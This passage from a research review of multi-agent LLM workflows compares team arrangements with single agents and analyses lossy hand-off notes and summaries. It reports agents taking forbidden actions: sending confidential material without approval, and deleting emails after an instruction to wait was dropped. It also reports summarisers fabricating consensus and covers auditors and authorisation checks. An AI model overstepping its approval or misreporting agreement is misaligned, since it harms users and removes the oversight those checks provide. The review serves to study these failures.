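Only EvoAgent beat the single agent across the ten benchmarks. AutoGen's writer and critic most closely resemble Barrak's executor and critic. AutoGen beat the single agent on one of the two coding tests and at following instructions, but on hard mathematics problems it scored 41 per cent to the single agent's 68 per cent, using about the same number of tokens. Its critic receives the writer's answers without the full record of the tools the writer used, which limits what it can check.

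A sequence of roles doesn't always use more tokens than a single agent. On the ten benchmarks, AutoGen, Jarvis and CAMEL used roughly a third to a half as many, while ChatEval used more than four times as many. ChatEval led on following instructions, with 85 per cent against the single agent's 63, but solved only 4 per cent of 30 competition mathematics problems, against 49.

On GAIA, Jarvis beat the single agent by 15 tasks and used fewer tokens. GAIA tasks often combine searching, reading files and calculating, so dividing them into subtasks may help. But this was one run, and with another model, Qwen3-32B, the single agent beat all six workflows. The saved responses for Jarvis also list only one model call per task, although its stages seem to need several, so they can't show which stage produced the gain.

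Fu and colleagues report an even higher score from a team with a planner, a solver, a verifier and a writer, which they ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with GPT-4.1 as the model. The solver had to send its answer and reasoning to the verifier, and the writer could save only answers that the verifier had confirmed. The team solved 66.7 per cent of the GAIA tasks, using about 53,000 tokens per task. This shows that a sequential team can do well with few tokens. However, its tools, limits and handling of tasks in batches all differed from those of the other workflows, and the researchers didn't test it without the verifier, so the result doesn't show that the sequence of roles was the reason.

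When separate agents cost more, it is partly because they reread the same text. A model that keeps a single conversation can reuse the computations it stored for earlier text. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* tested this on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of planning trips under many constraints. One model playing every role in a workflow succeeded as often as the separate agents, at a lower cost.

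### When review spoils more than it repairs

Fu and colleagues used the saved answers from one ChatEval run to count how often a wrong first answer to a school mathematics problem ended up right, and how often a right one ended up wrong. In 371 tasks, the program could read the first expert's answer directly and compare it with the final one.

| First answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
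|---|---|---|
| Right (350) | 314 | 36 |
| Wrong (21) | 6 | 15 |

The workflow made 10.3 per cent of the right answers wrong and corrected 28.6 per cent of the wrong ones. Since 94.3 per cent of the first answers were right, it spoiled six answers for every one it corrected, and accuracy fell to 86.3 per cent. At these rates, the workflow could only help a model whose initial accuracy was below about 74 per cent. But the correction rate is based on only 21 wrong answers, and a weaker model would also make different errors.

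Some of this harm arose after the experts' discussion. One question was how many pieces of fruit remain from 3 apples, 5 bananas and 6 oranges after someone eats 2. The first and last experts to speak both correctly answered 12, but the workflow's final answer was 10, so the error arose when the program extracted the result. A record of only the first and final answers would have made the other experts look responsible.

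### The scaling study

Kim and colleagues tested a single agent and the four kinds of team in their classification (independent, decentralised, centralised and hybrid). They ran 260 combinations in total, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks that require repeated interaction with tools or an environment. They kept tools, prompts and overall computing budgets the same. None of the four kinds of team is purely sequential.

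The results for PlanCraft, in which agents craft objects in the game Minecraft, are the most relevant to sequential work because each step depends on the one before. The single agent succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time, while the teams succeeded between 17.0 and 34.6 per cent of the time, a relative drop of 39 to 70 per cent. To make a diorite wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the material and crafted the wall. The centralised team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, although the lookup took only one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The teams also had to divide a fixed budget, so each agent had less to use. With a larger budget, the teams might have lost less accuracy, but they would have cost more to run.

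In financial analysis, by contrast, the centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent by having agents study news, company filings and operations in parallel. Unlike the steps in PlanCraft, these subtasks didn't depend on one another.

| Arrangement | Average success | Turns per task | Trace-level error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
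| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

On average, the centralised team took almost four times as many turns as the single agent to reach about the same success rate. Kim and colleagues also report that the team had 3.1 times fewer successes per thousand tokens. That figure is hard to reconcile with their statement that all arrangements used the same number of reasoning tokens in total, so the turn counts are the safer measure of overhead.

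The error factor of 17.2 for independent teams is an estimate, based on the text of the runs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not a count of wrong answers. Kim and colleagues estimate that using a team multiplied the number of failed tasks by only about 1.1 to 1.3. The figure is also little evidence of how errors pass from one agent to the next, since the agents in an independent team never read one another's work. The lower factor for centralised teams fits the idea that an orchestrator can catch errors before it combines the results. However, the factor did not significantly predict success once the researchers controlled for the teams' other features.

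Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. This fits the reasoning that a more accurate single agent leaves fewer errors to repair and more correct answers to harm. The threshold fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software engineering and command-line work. There are exceptions, such as a benchmark of office tasks on which the single agent reached 62.9 per cent and the decentralised team 66.4. The researchers call the threshold their most robust finding, but the underlying interaction between the single agent's score and the size of the team is no longer statistically significant when they allow for similarities between results from the same benchmark.

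A single agent can provide much of the record that a pipeline does. The program can have the agent answer a question, review its answer and then answer again, saving both answers. By running this on test questions with known answers, the designer can measure how often the review corrects a wrong answer (the repair rate) and how often it spoils a correct one (the harm rate), and then decide whether to keep the review.

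## A missing approval that stops blocking the action

The planner, executor and critic could all read the questions whose answers they passed on, but a hand-off note often carries something the next persona cannot check, such as an earlier finding that an action must wait. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to such findings. The reviewer found the problem in every run of the main experiment, but many of the notes written afterwards no longer blocked the action.

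### The vendor summary

The paper's opening example is a request to send a redacted vendor summary outside the company before a deadline. The summary describes non-public security controls, so company policy requires a security review first, and nobody has approved it. Three model calls handle the request.

1. A reviewer reads the full record. It reports that the approval is missing, marks this as a blocker and recommends requesting approval.
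2. A second call writes the hand-off note. The note describes the approval as "a formality that will be completed after", adds that it should not block the deadline, and ends with an instruction to send the summary.
3. An executor reads the note but not the policy. It acknowledges that the approval is missing, doesn't treat this as a reason to wait, and requests the send action.

Nobody granted approval between the first call and the third. The note still mentions approval, so a search for the word would find it, but the executor can now send the summary without approval.

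### Mentioning a requirement and keeping it binding

Sun and colleagues describe a complete blocker by four parts, $z=(s,q,o,f)$.

| Part | Reviewer's finding | Hand-off note |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status $s$ | Do not send the summary | The approval should not block the deadline |
| Unmet condition $q$ | Security review has not approved it | Still mentioned, as a formality |
| Responsible authority $o$ | The security reviewers | Nobody has to act before the summary goes out |
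| Permitted fallback $f$ | Request approval | Replaced by an instruction to send |

A requirement is binding if it bars the executor from an action until someone meets a condition. One can test this by deleting the sentence about the requirement and checking whether the executor may now do anything it could not do before. Deleting the reviewer's finding would permit sending, whereas deleting the sentence about a formality would change nothing, because the note already allows sending.

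The same thing could happen in the hospital's hand-off. The lawyer persona wrote that the hospital may publish its data once researchers have signed a data-use agreement. If the next persona shortens this to "publication is legally possible, and a data-use agreement is planned", the summary still includes the agreement but drops the condition that researchers sign it before the hospital publishes.

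### How often the blockers weakened

The main experiment had 1,296 runs on invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data or changing an audit log. Each task fixed the goal, the rule, the blocker and the possible actions before any model wrote a note. The experiment used five models in six configurations, since DeepSeek V4 Pro ran both with and without extended reasoning.

In the control runs, the executor received the complete blocker. In the other runs, the researchers put the note's writer in a situation that might weaken the blocker. They counted a blocker as weakened if the note dropped an essential part of it, put it off or turned it into a caveat. The table shows the main conditions.

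| How the blocker reached the executor | Runs | Blocker weakened | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on complete | 192 | 0% | 0% |
| Left to another owner to resolve | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Set beside a similar case from the past | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Set among repeated statements that the risk is low | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Absorbed into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
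| Compressed over several steps | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compressed in a format that keeps the blocker's fields | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |

Leaving the approval to another owner was the most dangerous condition. In one such case, the note made the executor responsible for getting approval without naming anyone who could give it, and an old memory note looked like permission.

Multi-step compression damaged almost every note but led to about half as many forbidden actions, possibly because 46 per cent of the compressed notes kept the permitted fallback, which gave the executor something safe to do. Compression doesn't always keep the rate low, though. In a separate test, notes compressed over four simulated steps led to forbidden actions in 79.2 per cent of runs. Those notes also presented delivery as already agreed, which may have mattered more than their length.

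The averages also hide large differences between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's two configurations accounted for a third of the runs but about four fifths of the forbidden actions. With GPT-5.4-mini, 22.7 per cent of blockers weakened, but the executor never chose a forbidden action. The finding that hand-offs weaken blockers therefore holds for more models than the finding that weakened blockers lead to forbidden actions.

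### Repairing the note or checking the action

Sun and colleagues then took 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged, and ran each with two executors, giving 128 runs per condition. In some conditions they restored parts of the blocker. In others they left the notes unchanged and varied what the executor was told at the moment of acting. "Repair" here means restoring the note, not correcting an answer as it did in the pipeline of planner, executor and critic.

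| Change | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four parts restored | 99.2% | 0% |
| All except the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except the unmet condition | 90.6% | 0% |
| All except the fallback | 91.4% | 0% |
| Note unchanged, executor told to check visible authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |
| Note unchanged, executor under a strict authorisation rule | 85.9% | 0% |

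Restoring the fallback also replaced the note's recommended action with the safe one, which made the right choice easy. This can't be the whole explanation, because no forbidden actions occurred when the researchers restored everything except the fallback.

Another test added one part of the repair at a time to freshly written notes for the executor. Without any repair, 81.2 per cent of runs ended in a forbidden action. Adding only the unmet condition lowered this to 73.4 per cent, while adding only the stop status lowered it to zero.

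The authorisation check worked almost as well as a full repair, with two forbidden actions in 128 runs. But it did not change the notes, and 95.3 per cent of them still contained a weakened blocker. A designer who looked only at the final actions would conclude that the hand-off worked. More forbidden actions could follow if a planner without the check read the same note, or if someone removed the check to save a model call. Sun and colleagues suggest testing a second reader but did not do so.

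The two measures protect different things, so a designer can use both. The check guards one action, and the repair also helps everyone who reads the note later, including an investigator. Repair takes little work when the reviewer has already recorded the four parts, because the program can copy them into the note word for word. The control runs did this and had no weakened blockers or forbidden actions.

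### How far these figures carry

The executor's instructions partly explain the result. The executor was told to treat the note as authoritative, to take a safe fallback if the note contained an explicit blocker, and not to stop for a mere caveat. It was therefore following its instructions when it read about a "formality" and sent the summary. The stop status worked so well partly because the executor had been told to look for an explicit blocker. A real executor might look up the policy or ask someone, and would then do better than the executor did here.

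In the multi-step conditions, one model call wrote both an imagined sequence of stages and the final note, without involving several personas. In a real chain, each call would see only what the previous one passed on, and the loss could be larger or smaller. The researchers also built the workflow in AutoGen and in LangGraph, another toolkit for such systems. Leaving the approval to another owner weakened six of eight blockers in AutoGen and five of eight in LangGraph. These results are in the same direction, but there are too few cases to estimate a rate.

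The tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of actions, and nobody could grant the approval during a run. The conditions were also chosen to stress-test the blocker, so 76.7 per cent is not an estimate of how often ordinary notes fail.

The scoring is more reliable. It relied partly on status fields that the note-writing model filled in itself. However, a panel of five other models judged 240 notes without seeing the scores, and agreed with 93 per cent of the scores on whether the blocker could still guide action. The panel agreed with only 65 per cent on whether a note preserved the responsible authority, so those figures are less reliable.

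### Facts survive while their limits disappear

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss in *Facts Without Rules*, without steering the writer towards it. They had models summarise conversations that contained both useful facts and limits on their use, such as "for the coordinator only". They scored how well the summaries preserved each, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully preserved). When summaries could have only 25 words, the score for limits fell from 0.95 to 0.69 with GPT-5-mini and from 0.92 to 0.56 with Qwen3-32B. The score for facts stayed above 0.97 with both models.

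The wording of a limit affected whether the next model followed it. With no limit in the note, GPT-5-mini revealed the private fact in 44 of 48 runs. That fell to 35 runs when the note said "use discretion", six when it said "please consider not disclosing", and two when it plainly stated that the fact was confidential. A second detector that also counted paraphrases found more leaks, but the same sharp drop between "use discretion" and the clearer wordings. When GPT-5-mini had the whole conversation and no hand-off took place, it leaked the fact in 20 of 48 runs, so an explicit note could work better than the full text.

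The loss can also make a workflow too strict. *Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) tested bank compliance checks. In one task, a customer has the same name as a politically exposed person, meaning someone whose public office calls for extra scrutiny, but a different birth date and nationality, so the right decision is to approve the customer. When the note leaves out these two differences, the persona that decides receives only the suspicious name match and escalates the case. The error appears in that persona's decision, although the information was lost earlier, in the note.

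In Li and Wang's tasks with two hand-offs, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 9 of 16 relevant facts in a fixed pipeline and 22 of 26 when an orchestrator delegated the work. GPT-4.1-mini lost 1 of 30 and 1 of 18, respectively. A single agent lost none because it had no hand-offs. The results suggest that better models write better hand-off notes, but the samples are small, and the systems handled only 8 of 596 cases correctly from start to finish.

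A program that shortens a single agent's history creates the same risk. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions while it had the full conversation. After the program replaced the conversation with a summary, and a scripted message prompted the agent to continue, the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary left out the instruction.

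Deletions still occurred in 13 sessions when the instruction was repeated after the summary. In the session the researchers print, the summary had also described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, and that change of goal may persist after the instruction is restored. Summarising need not cause this harm, since Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, found no violations when summaries kept the limits on an agent's authority, but violations in 87 per cent of runs when summaries omitted them.

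### One summary or a summary of summaries

Each persona in a chain usually writes its note from the previous note. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated the losses caused by this practice from those caused by keeping notes short. The experiment used 56 small text games with hidden rules, scored from 0 to 5. One agent made eight attempts at a game and remembered everything. In the chain, eight agents made one attempt each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters.

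Two further chains isolated the causes. In one, each new agent received the full record of earlier attempts instead of a note. In the other, agents received a 300-character note, but its writer could read the full record. If $M$ is the score of the agent with memory, $F$ the score with the full record, $C$ the score with notes written from the record, and $R$ the score of the ordinary chain, the loss is

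$$M-R=(M-F)+(F-C)+(C-R).$$

The three terms are the cost of changing agents, of compressing once and of compressing repeatedly. For GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten games where its loss was largest, the average scores over the last four attempts give

$$4.24-1.65=-0.05+0.82+1.82=2.59.$$

Changing agents caused no measurable loss, and 70 per cent of the loss came from summarising summaries. This effect is probably exaggerated because the games chosen were those with the largest loss. Over all 56 games, writing from the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost, or 61 per cent.

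Liu's explanation is that a writer cannot pass on a rule it has not yet worked out, and that the observations needed to work it out are lost with the earlier records. That can't explain the vendor summary, where the reviewer had already reached the right conclusion. In both cases, though, a suitable remedy is for the program to keep the original record and give it to whoever writes the next note.

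### When a structured format helps

The evidence for using fixed fields to prevent vague notes is mixed. In Liu's games, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.57 when asked for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, and 1.65 when asked for a plain note of the same length. With 600 characters, it did worse with the ledger than with the plain note, scoring 1.95 against 2.48.

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) compared formats on programming work. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points and had a second agent continue from the same files, with or without notes.

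| Second agent | Files only | Free notes | Structured notes | Full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% | 51.4% | 50.8% | 52.5% |
| Gemma | 42.5% | 44.2% | 43.6% | 49.2% |
| Devstral | 34.3% | 43.6% | 44.8% | 49.2% |

The share of tasks solved never differed by more than 1.2 percentage points between free and structured notes. Both reduced the number of steps the second agent needed by 20 to 46 per cent compared with having only the files. Structured notes are still more practical for tracing, because the program fills in some fields from its logs, such as the changed files and the last test command, and a reader knows where to look for them.

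Fields helped much more when they held a specific limit and someone had filled them in correctly. In *Facts Without Rules*, each private fact could carry a list of the people allowed to see it. With correct lists, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B leaked nothing in 48 runs each. When the researchers reversed the lists, GPT-5-mini leaked in 44 runs, as often as with no limit. With errors in 10 per cent of the entries, each model leaked in four runs. The researchers supplied the correct lists, so the test does not show that a model would fill them in reliably.

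*Lost in Context Compaction* comes closer to a usable method. In its controlled tests, the summarising programs kept an average of only 17 per cent of users' standing instructions. More than 90 per cent survived when a separate step extracted the instructions and the program attached them to the finished summary, so the summariser no longer had to balance the task against its limits. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that a field-preserving format reduced loss. However, a quarter of the blockers still weakened in that format, so a format alone does not guarantee that its fields are correct.

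### Checking against the original request

A program can also compare each action with the user's original request, instead of relying on the notes in between. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried this on 600 office tasks in which the user reserved some actions for explicit approval. A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1 per cent of tasks. In teams where supervisors delegated work, the rate rose from 2.7 per cent with one level of supervisors to 19.8 per cent with three. The deeper teams also had more agents and hand-offs, so the number of levels may not be the only cause.

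Comparing every pending action with the original request reduced these violations for all six model configurations and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall. The researchers also tried passing down the chain a list of permissions, which each level could narrow. This blocked up to 54.5 per cent of the calls the task required and lowered task completion by up to 36.3 percentage points.

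Ordinary code can do part of this checking. If the hospital's requirements are in a list that a program can evaluate, such as "every researcher has signed the agreement", the program can block publication until every item is true. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Signed but Not Safe* that such code catches decisions that break a listed requirement, but cannot recover the original requirement if a model extracted it wrongly from the request. If the list says "researchers have received the agreement" instead, the code will allow publication once they have received it, even if nobody has signed. Someone at the hospital therefore has to compare the list with the original request before the program uses it.

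## A committee summary that reports agreement nobody reached

A hand-off note can omit a condition that one persona stated clearly. Summarising several personas' views is harder, because their judgements may not combine into one consistent position, even when each persona reasons soundly. If the summariser must still give a single recommendation, it may report an agreement that the personas never reached.

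### Majorities that contradict one another

Suppose the hospital's three advisers accept that it should publish its patient data if and only if the data are anonymous and the patients' consent covers publication. They judge the case as follows.

| | Data are anonymous | Consent covers publication | Hospital should publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Yes | No | No |
| Statistician | No | Yes | No |
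| Ethicist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each adviser is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. They illustrate it with a court of three judges who must decide whether a valid contract existed, whether the defendant breached it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable. The defendant goes free if the judges vote only on liability, but is liable if they vote on the first two questions and derive the answer to the third. In another of their examples, three employees unanimously reject a pay sacrifice, although a majority accepts each of the three reasons for it.

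A one-paragraph summary that gives the hospital a single recommendation with reasons has to leave out one of the majority findings. If it recommends against publishing because consent is missing, it omits that two advisers considered the consent sufficient. If it recommends against publishing because patients could be identified, it omits that two advisers considered the data anonymous. If it recommends publishing because both conditions hold, it omits that two advisers opposed publication. An accurate paragraph could state that two advisers oppose publication for different reasons, each of which the other two reject, but it would then be reporting a disagreement rather than a shared position with shared reasons.

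Majority voting can improve accuracy on a single question, but no better way of counting removes this problem. List and Pettit prove a general theorem, which the hospital's case illustrates. If a rule treats all advisers alike and all statements alike, it must give the same verdict to statements with equal support. "The data are anonymous", "consent covers publication" and "the hospital should not publish" each have two supporters, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory. If the rule rejects them and has to settle every question, it accepts that the hospital should publish, which implies that both conditions hold, even though the rule has rejected both.

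Using numbers instead of yes-or-no answers doesn't help either. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) shows that averages and medians of consistent estimates can be inconsistent with one another. Suppose three advisers estimate that the data set will have 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 records, and that 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the patients, respectively, are identifiable. Their estimates of the number of identifiable patients are then 300, 400 and 300. The averages are 2,000 records, 20 per cent and 333 identifiable patients, but 20 per cent of 2,000 is 400.

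List and Pettit describe several ways out, each of which gives something up:

- **Let one member decide.** The result is consistent but ignores the others. A workflow does this when a chair persona has the last word.
- **Vote on the premises and derive the conclusion.** The hospital would publish, against the wishes of two advisers. People may also disagree about which questions count as premises.
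- **Bring the members' views closer together.** The dilemma disappears if an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who answer yes are all on one side. No order of the three advisers achieves this.
- **Require a larger majority and leave some questions open.** With $k$ questions, the group accepts an answer only if more than $(k-1)/k$ of its members support it.

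The last rule is safe because fewer than $1/k$ of the members reject any accepted answer. Across $k$ questions, at least one member must therefore accept all of the accepted answers, and since that member is consistent, those answers are consistent with each other. For the hospital's three questions, the threshold is more than two thirds, which means all three advisers. They are not unanimous on any of the questions, so the committee would report no collective view.

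### A summariser that had to find a compromise

Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, built a program that can report such an outcome and tested it on 90 debates in simulated crisis committees with a fixed budget. Their *Decoupling Thought from Speech* (2026) describes how they generated the debates. Three personas, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, argue about a blackout, a biological containment failure or an orbital strike. One prioritizes the survival of core facilities, another vetoes sacrificing some people or assets for the sake of others, and the third prioritizes the order of the whole system. During the debate, the program introduces shocks such as missing information, cascading failures and forced trade-offs.

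The new program, called the Active Provenance Gate, takes over when the debate ends. ("Provenance" means the record of where a claim came from.)

1. The program gathers the public transcript, the documents the personas retrieved and their private plans into a fixed record.
2. Gemini 3 Flash writes a summary. Its prompt pushes it towards consensus and gives it no explicit way to answer that there is none.
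3. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the auditor, checks whether each sentence follows from the record.
4. If too few sentences pass, the program tells the summariser to remove or neutralise the unsupported ones and try again, up to a limit of three iterations.
5. If the summary still fails, the program withholds it and issues a divergence report, which lists unresolved claims and the sources that seem to conflict.

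The score that decides between publishing and blocking is provenance fidelity:

$$PF=\frac{\text{supported sentences}}{\text{all sentences}}.$$

The program publishes a summary only if this score is at least 0.95. If $u$ of the summary's $n$ sentences are unsupported, the requirement is $1-u/n\ge 0.95$, or $u\le n/20$. A summary of fewer than 20 sentences therefore can't have any unsupported sentences. One unsupported sentence in a 19-sentence summary lowers the score to 0.947, which is too low to publish, while a 20-sentence summary can have one.

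Masłowski and Chudziak chose a threshold of 0.95 after comparing it with 0.77 and 0.99 in ten preliminary runs each. For summaries of fewer than twenty sentences, 0.95 and 0.99 are the same rule, so any difference in their results would be due to chance.

### What the repairs achieved

| | High conflict | Low conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of the first summary | 0.288 | 0.183 |
| Fidelity after repair | 0.617 | 0.586 |
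| Summaries still blocked | 75% | 60% |

Repair more than doubled average fidelity under high conflict and more than tripled it under low conflict. But these averages include blocked summaries, which remained poor. Since every published summary scored at least 0.95, the blocked ones must have averaged about 0.5 under high conflict and 0.3 under low conflict.

In Masłowski and Chudziak's results, fewer than one in five sentences in the first summaries had support under low conflict, a worse result than under high conflict. This is hard to reconcile with their claims that conflict between the personas causes the unsupported sentences and that a conventional summariser works as intended when conflict is mild. Something present in both conditions must explain most of the problem. One possible cause is the debate itself, since the personas had to defend mutually exclusive policies whether or not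 the shocks were severe.

The share of blocked summaries rises with conflict, but the evidence is thin. The published percentages would fit 15 blocked summaries in 20 high-conflict debates and 42 in 70 low-conflict ones, which together match the 63.3 per cent rejection rate reported elsewhere in the paper. If those counts are right, three fewer blocked summaries in the high-conflict group would make the two rates equal.

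The summariser's prompt is another likely cause. Masłowski and Chudziak deliberately left out a no-consensus option to imitate settings where someone has to recommend an action under time pressure. That is realistic, but the experiment therefore can't show how often a summariser would report false agreement if it were allowed to report a split. The obvious comparison is to run the same model with an added instruction to state who holds which view if the personas disagree. That instruction might remove much of the problem without an auditor.

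The summariser in *MAVEN* (2026) must look for contradictions between several drafts and either "state them objectively" or choose the side with stronger evidence. If it chooses a side, it can leave out the other view, even though its prompt calls the result a "consensus draft".

### The auditor as judge of its own repairs

The same auditor tells the summariser which sentences to change and then scores the result. A higher score therefore shows that the summariser has become better at satisfying this auditor, but the summary may not be more accurate. Masłowski and Chudziak acknowledge the risk of circularity and say a comparison with human annotations is still needed.

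The audit results depend heavily on which model is the auditor. When Gemini 3 Flash audited its own summaries, it approved 85.6 per cent of what the paper calls structurally unsafe compromises. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same texts a fidelity of 0.300. Masłowski and Chudziak conclude that the auditor needs to be a different, more capable model than the writer. That is plausible, but the result shows only that the two models disagree, and Gemini 3.1 Pro may have been too strict about many of the sentences.

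Strictness is a real concern, because a recommendation often goes beyond anything in the record. Suppose the hospital's summary has three sentences.

| Sentence | Follows from the record? | Should the hospital object? |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer considers the data anonymous. | Yes | No |
| All three advisers support publishing coarser data. | No | Yes, because they never agreed to this |
| The hospital could ask the patients for new consent. | No | No, it is a new proposal |

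The fidelity is 1/3. Removing the false report of agreement raises it to only 1/2, so the program would still block the summary because of a sensible suggestion. The crisis committees' summaries were supposed to contain recommendations, and a compromise that no persona had proposed would count against them just as a false claim that everyone had accepted it would. This may explain some of the very low initial scores. A better check would require support only for statements about the facts or what the personas said, and would have the summariser label its own proposals.

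High fidelity doesn't guarantee a fair summary either, because the measure detects additions but not omissions. This summary scores a perfect 1 because both sentences are true to the record: "The lawyer considers the data anonymous. The ethicist considers the consent sufficient and supports publication." But it leaves out that two of the three advisers opposed publication.

Omissions can begin before anyone writes a summary. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided the facts of 1,754 ethical and news questions among personas with opposing views and counted which facts they still mentioned in each round. After three rounds in which all personas read one another, groups using GPT-4.1 mentioned 46.5 per cent of the important facts in the ethical cases and 32.2 per cent in the news cases. Groups using Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 mentioned between 65 and 78 per cent. A summary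 of the last round could be completely accurate and still omit most of what the personas knew at the start. However, a fact counts as lost if nobody repeats it, so a summariser given the complete transcript could still recover it from the first round.

The repairs also changed more than the flagged sentences. In the sessions that recovered, the final summary kept 97.3 per cent of the original length but had little overlap in meaning with the first draft. Masłowski and Chudziak take this as a sign that the summariser rebuilt its advice around verified material instead of deleting text, but they did not measure whether the new advice was good. The instruction to "neutralise" a claim can lead to vague wording, and Sun and colleagues' hand-off notes showed that soft wording can remove a requirement's force.

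### Who trusts a report of failure

Masłowski and Chudziak also showed 33 people the records of two debates, each with an ordinary summary and the gate's report. Most participants were students or graduates, mainly in technical subjects. They trusted the summary and the gate's report about equally in the debate about allocating energy. The other debate was a deadlock in which any gain for one side was a loss for another, and the gate produced a divergence report. Participants rated their trust in that report at 3.27 out of five on average, compared with 2.45 for the ordinary summary, a statistically significant difference. Twenty-five of the 33 considered the divergence report more faithful to the evidence, while two thirds found the ordinary summaries more fluent and diplomatic.

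The paper's abstract overstates this as a preference for explicit failure reports in critical scenarios. The participants compared two texts about one deadlock, and the figure of over 75 per cent concerns faithfulness to the evidence. They also had the debate record. A hospital board that receives only the summary could not check it against the record, and might well trust the more fluent text. The study supports giving readers access to the record at least as much as it supports the divergence report.

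A divergence report can mislead too. The program issues one when a summary repeatedly fails the audit, which may happen because the summariser wrote badly or the auditor was too strict. Under low conflict, 60 per cent of debates ended in a divergence report. Some of those reports may have described a deadlock when the committee had largely agreed.

A program can ask the personas whether they accept a summary. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a moderator summarized a debate between three stakeholder personas and showed them the summary. None rejected it outright and at least two always agreed, but they never reached full agreement because each persona demanded a different change. When the program later held a yes-or-no vote on a summary, all three personas accepted it in 95.1 per cent of cases. Part of this increase may come from the yes-or-no format, since a persona that wants one more change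 has to accept or reject the whole text. The vote still produces a useful record of which stakeholders refused and why. The hospital's program should save the requested changes as well as the votes.

### Merging opinions before writing

Another approach is to work out the group's overall view with a formula instead of leaving it to the summariser. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) tested this on 914 films with about 94 critics' reviews each. A model first extracts each critic's opinion of seven aspects: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success. The formula then merges these opinions, and a model turns the merged result into prose.

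The formula looks for the set of verdicts that disagrees least with the critics. If $w_j$ is the collective verdict on aspect $j$ (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and $c_j$ is a critic's score between 0 and 1, the total disagreement is

$$D(w)=\sum_{\text{critics}}\sum_j |w_j-c_j|.$$

If several sets of verdicts tie for the lowest total, the program averages them.

Aghaebe and colleagues compared this with a prompt that had the model combine all the reviews directly. GPT-4.1 graded the summaries out of 10 on criteria including how clearly they expressed disagreement between reviewers.

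| Summarising model | Reviews combined directly | Opinions merged first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama, 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen, 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen, 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

Merging first helped the two Llama models greatly, made little difference to the Qwen models and lowered GPT-5's score. The Llama models may have done poorly without merging because the input was too long. When given all the reviews of the film *The Words*, both produced programming instructions instead of a summary. After merging, they had only seven short statements to combine.

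The method is also closer to majority voting than calling it an alternative suggests. Each aspect contributes separately to the total, so without further constraints the formula can settle each one separately. If the critics' scores are all 0 or 1, the result is the majority verdict on each aspect. A film whose pacing 70 critics liked and 24 disliked gets the same result for pacing as one whose pacing all 94 liked. The summariser can therefore write that the visuals are strong and the plot is weak, but it has no information about how the critics split on either. For *The Words*, GPT-5's summary of the merged opinions contrasts good visuals with thin plotting and doesn't mention that critics disagreed. The grader may have given credit for this kind of contrast.

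Without constraints, the formula gives the contradictory majority row in the hospital case: anonymous, consent sufficient, do not publish. It can also take a constraint, such as the rule to publish if and only if both conditions hold, which leaves only four possible sets of verdicts.

| Collective position | Distance to lawyer | To statistician | To ethicist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, consent, publish | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
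| Anonymous, no consent, don't publish | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Not anonymous, consent, don't publish | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Not anonymous, no consent, don't publish | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The three advisers' own positions tie. Aghaebe and colleagues' program averages tied positions, which here gives 2/3 for anonymity, 2/3 for consent and 1/3 for publication. These are the original vote shares, so a summariser that received only those numbers would face the same contradiction. If the program listed the tied positions instead, the hospital would see that no coherent compromise is closer to the committee than the views its members already hold.

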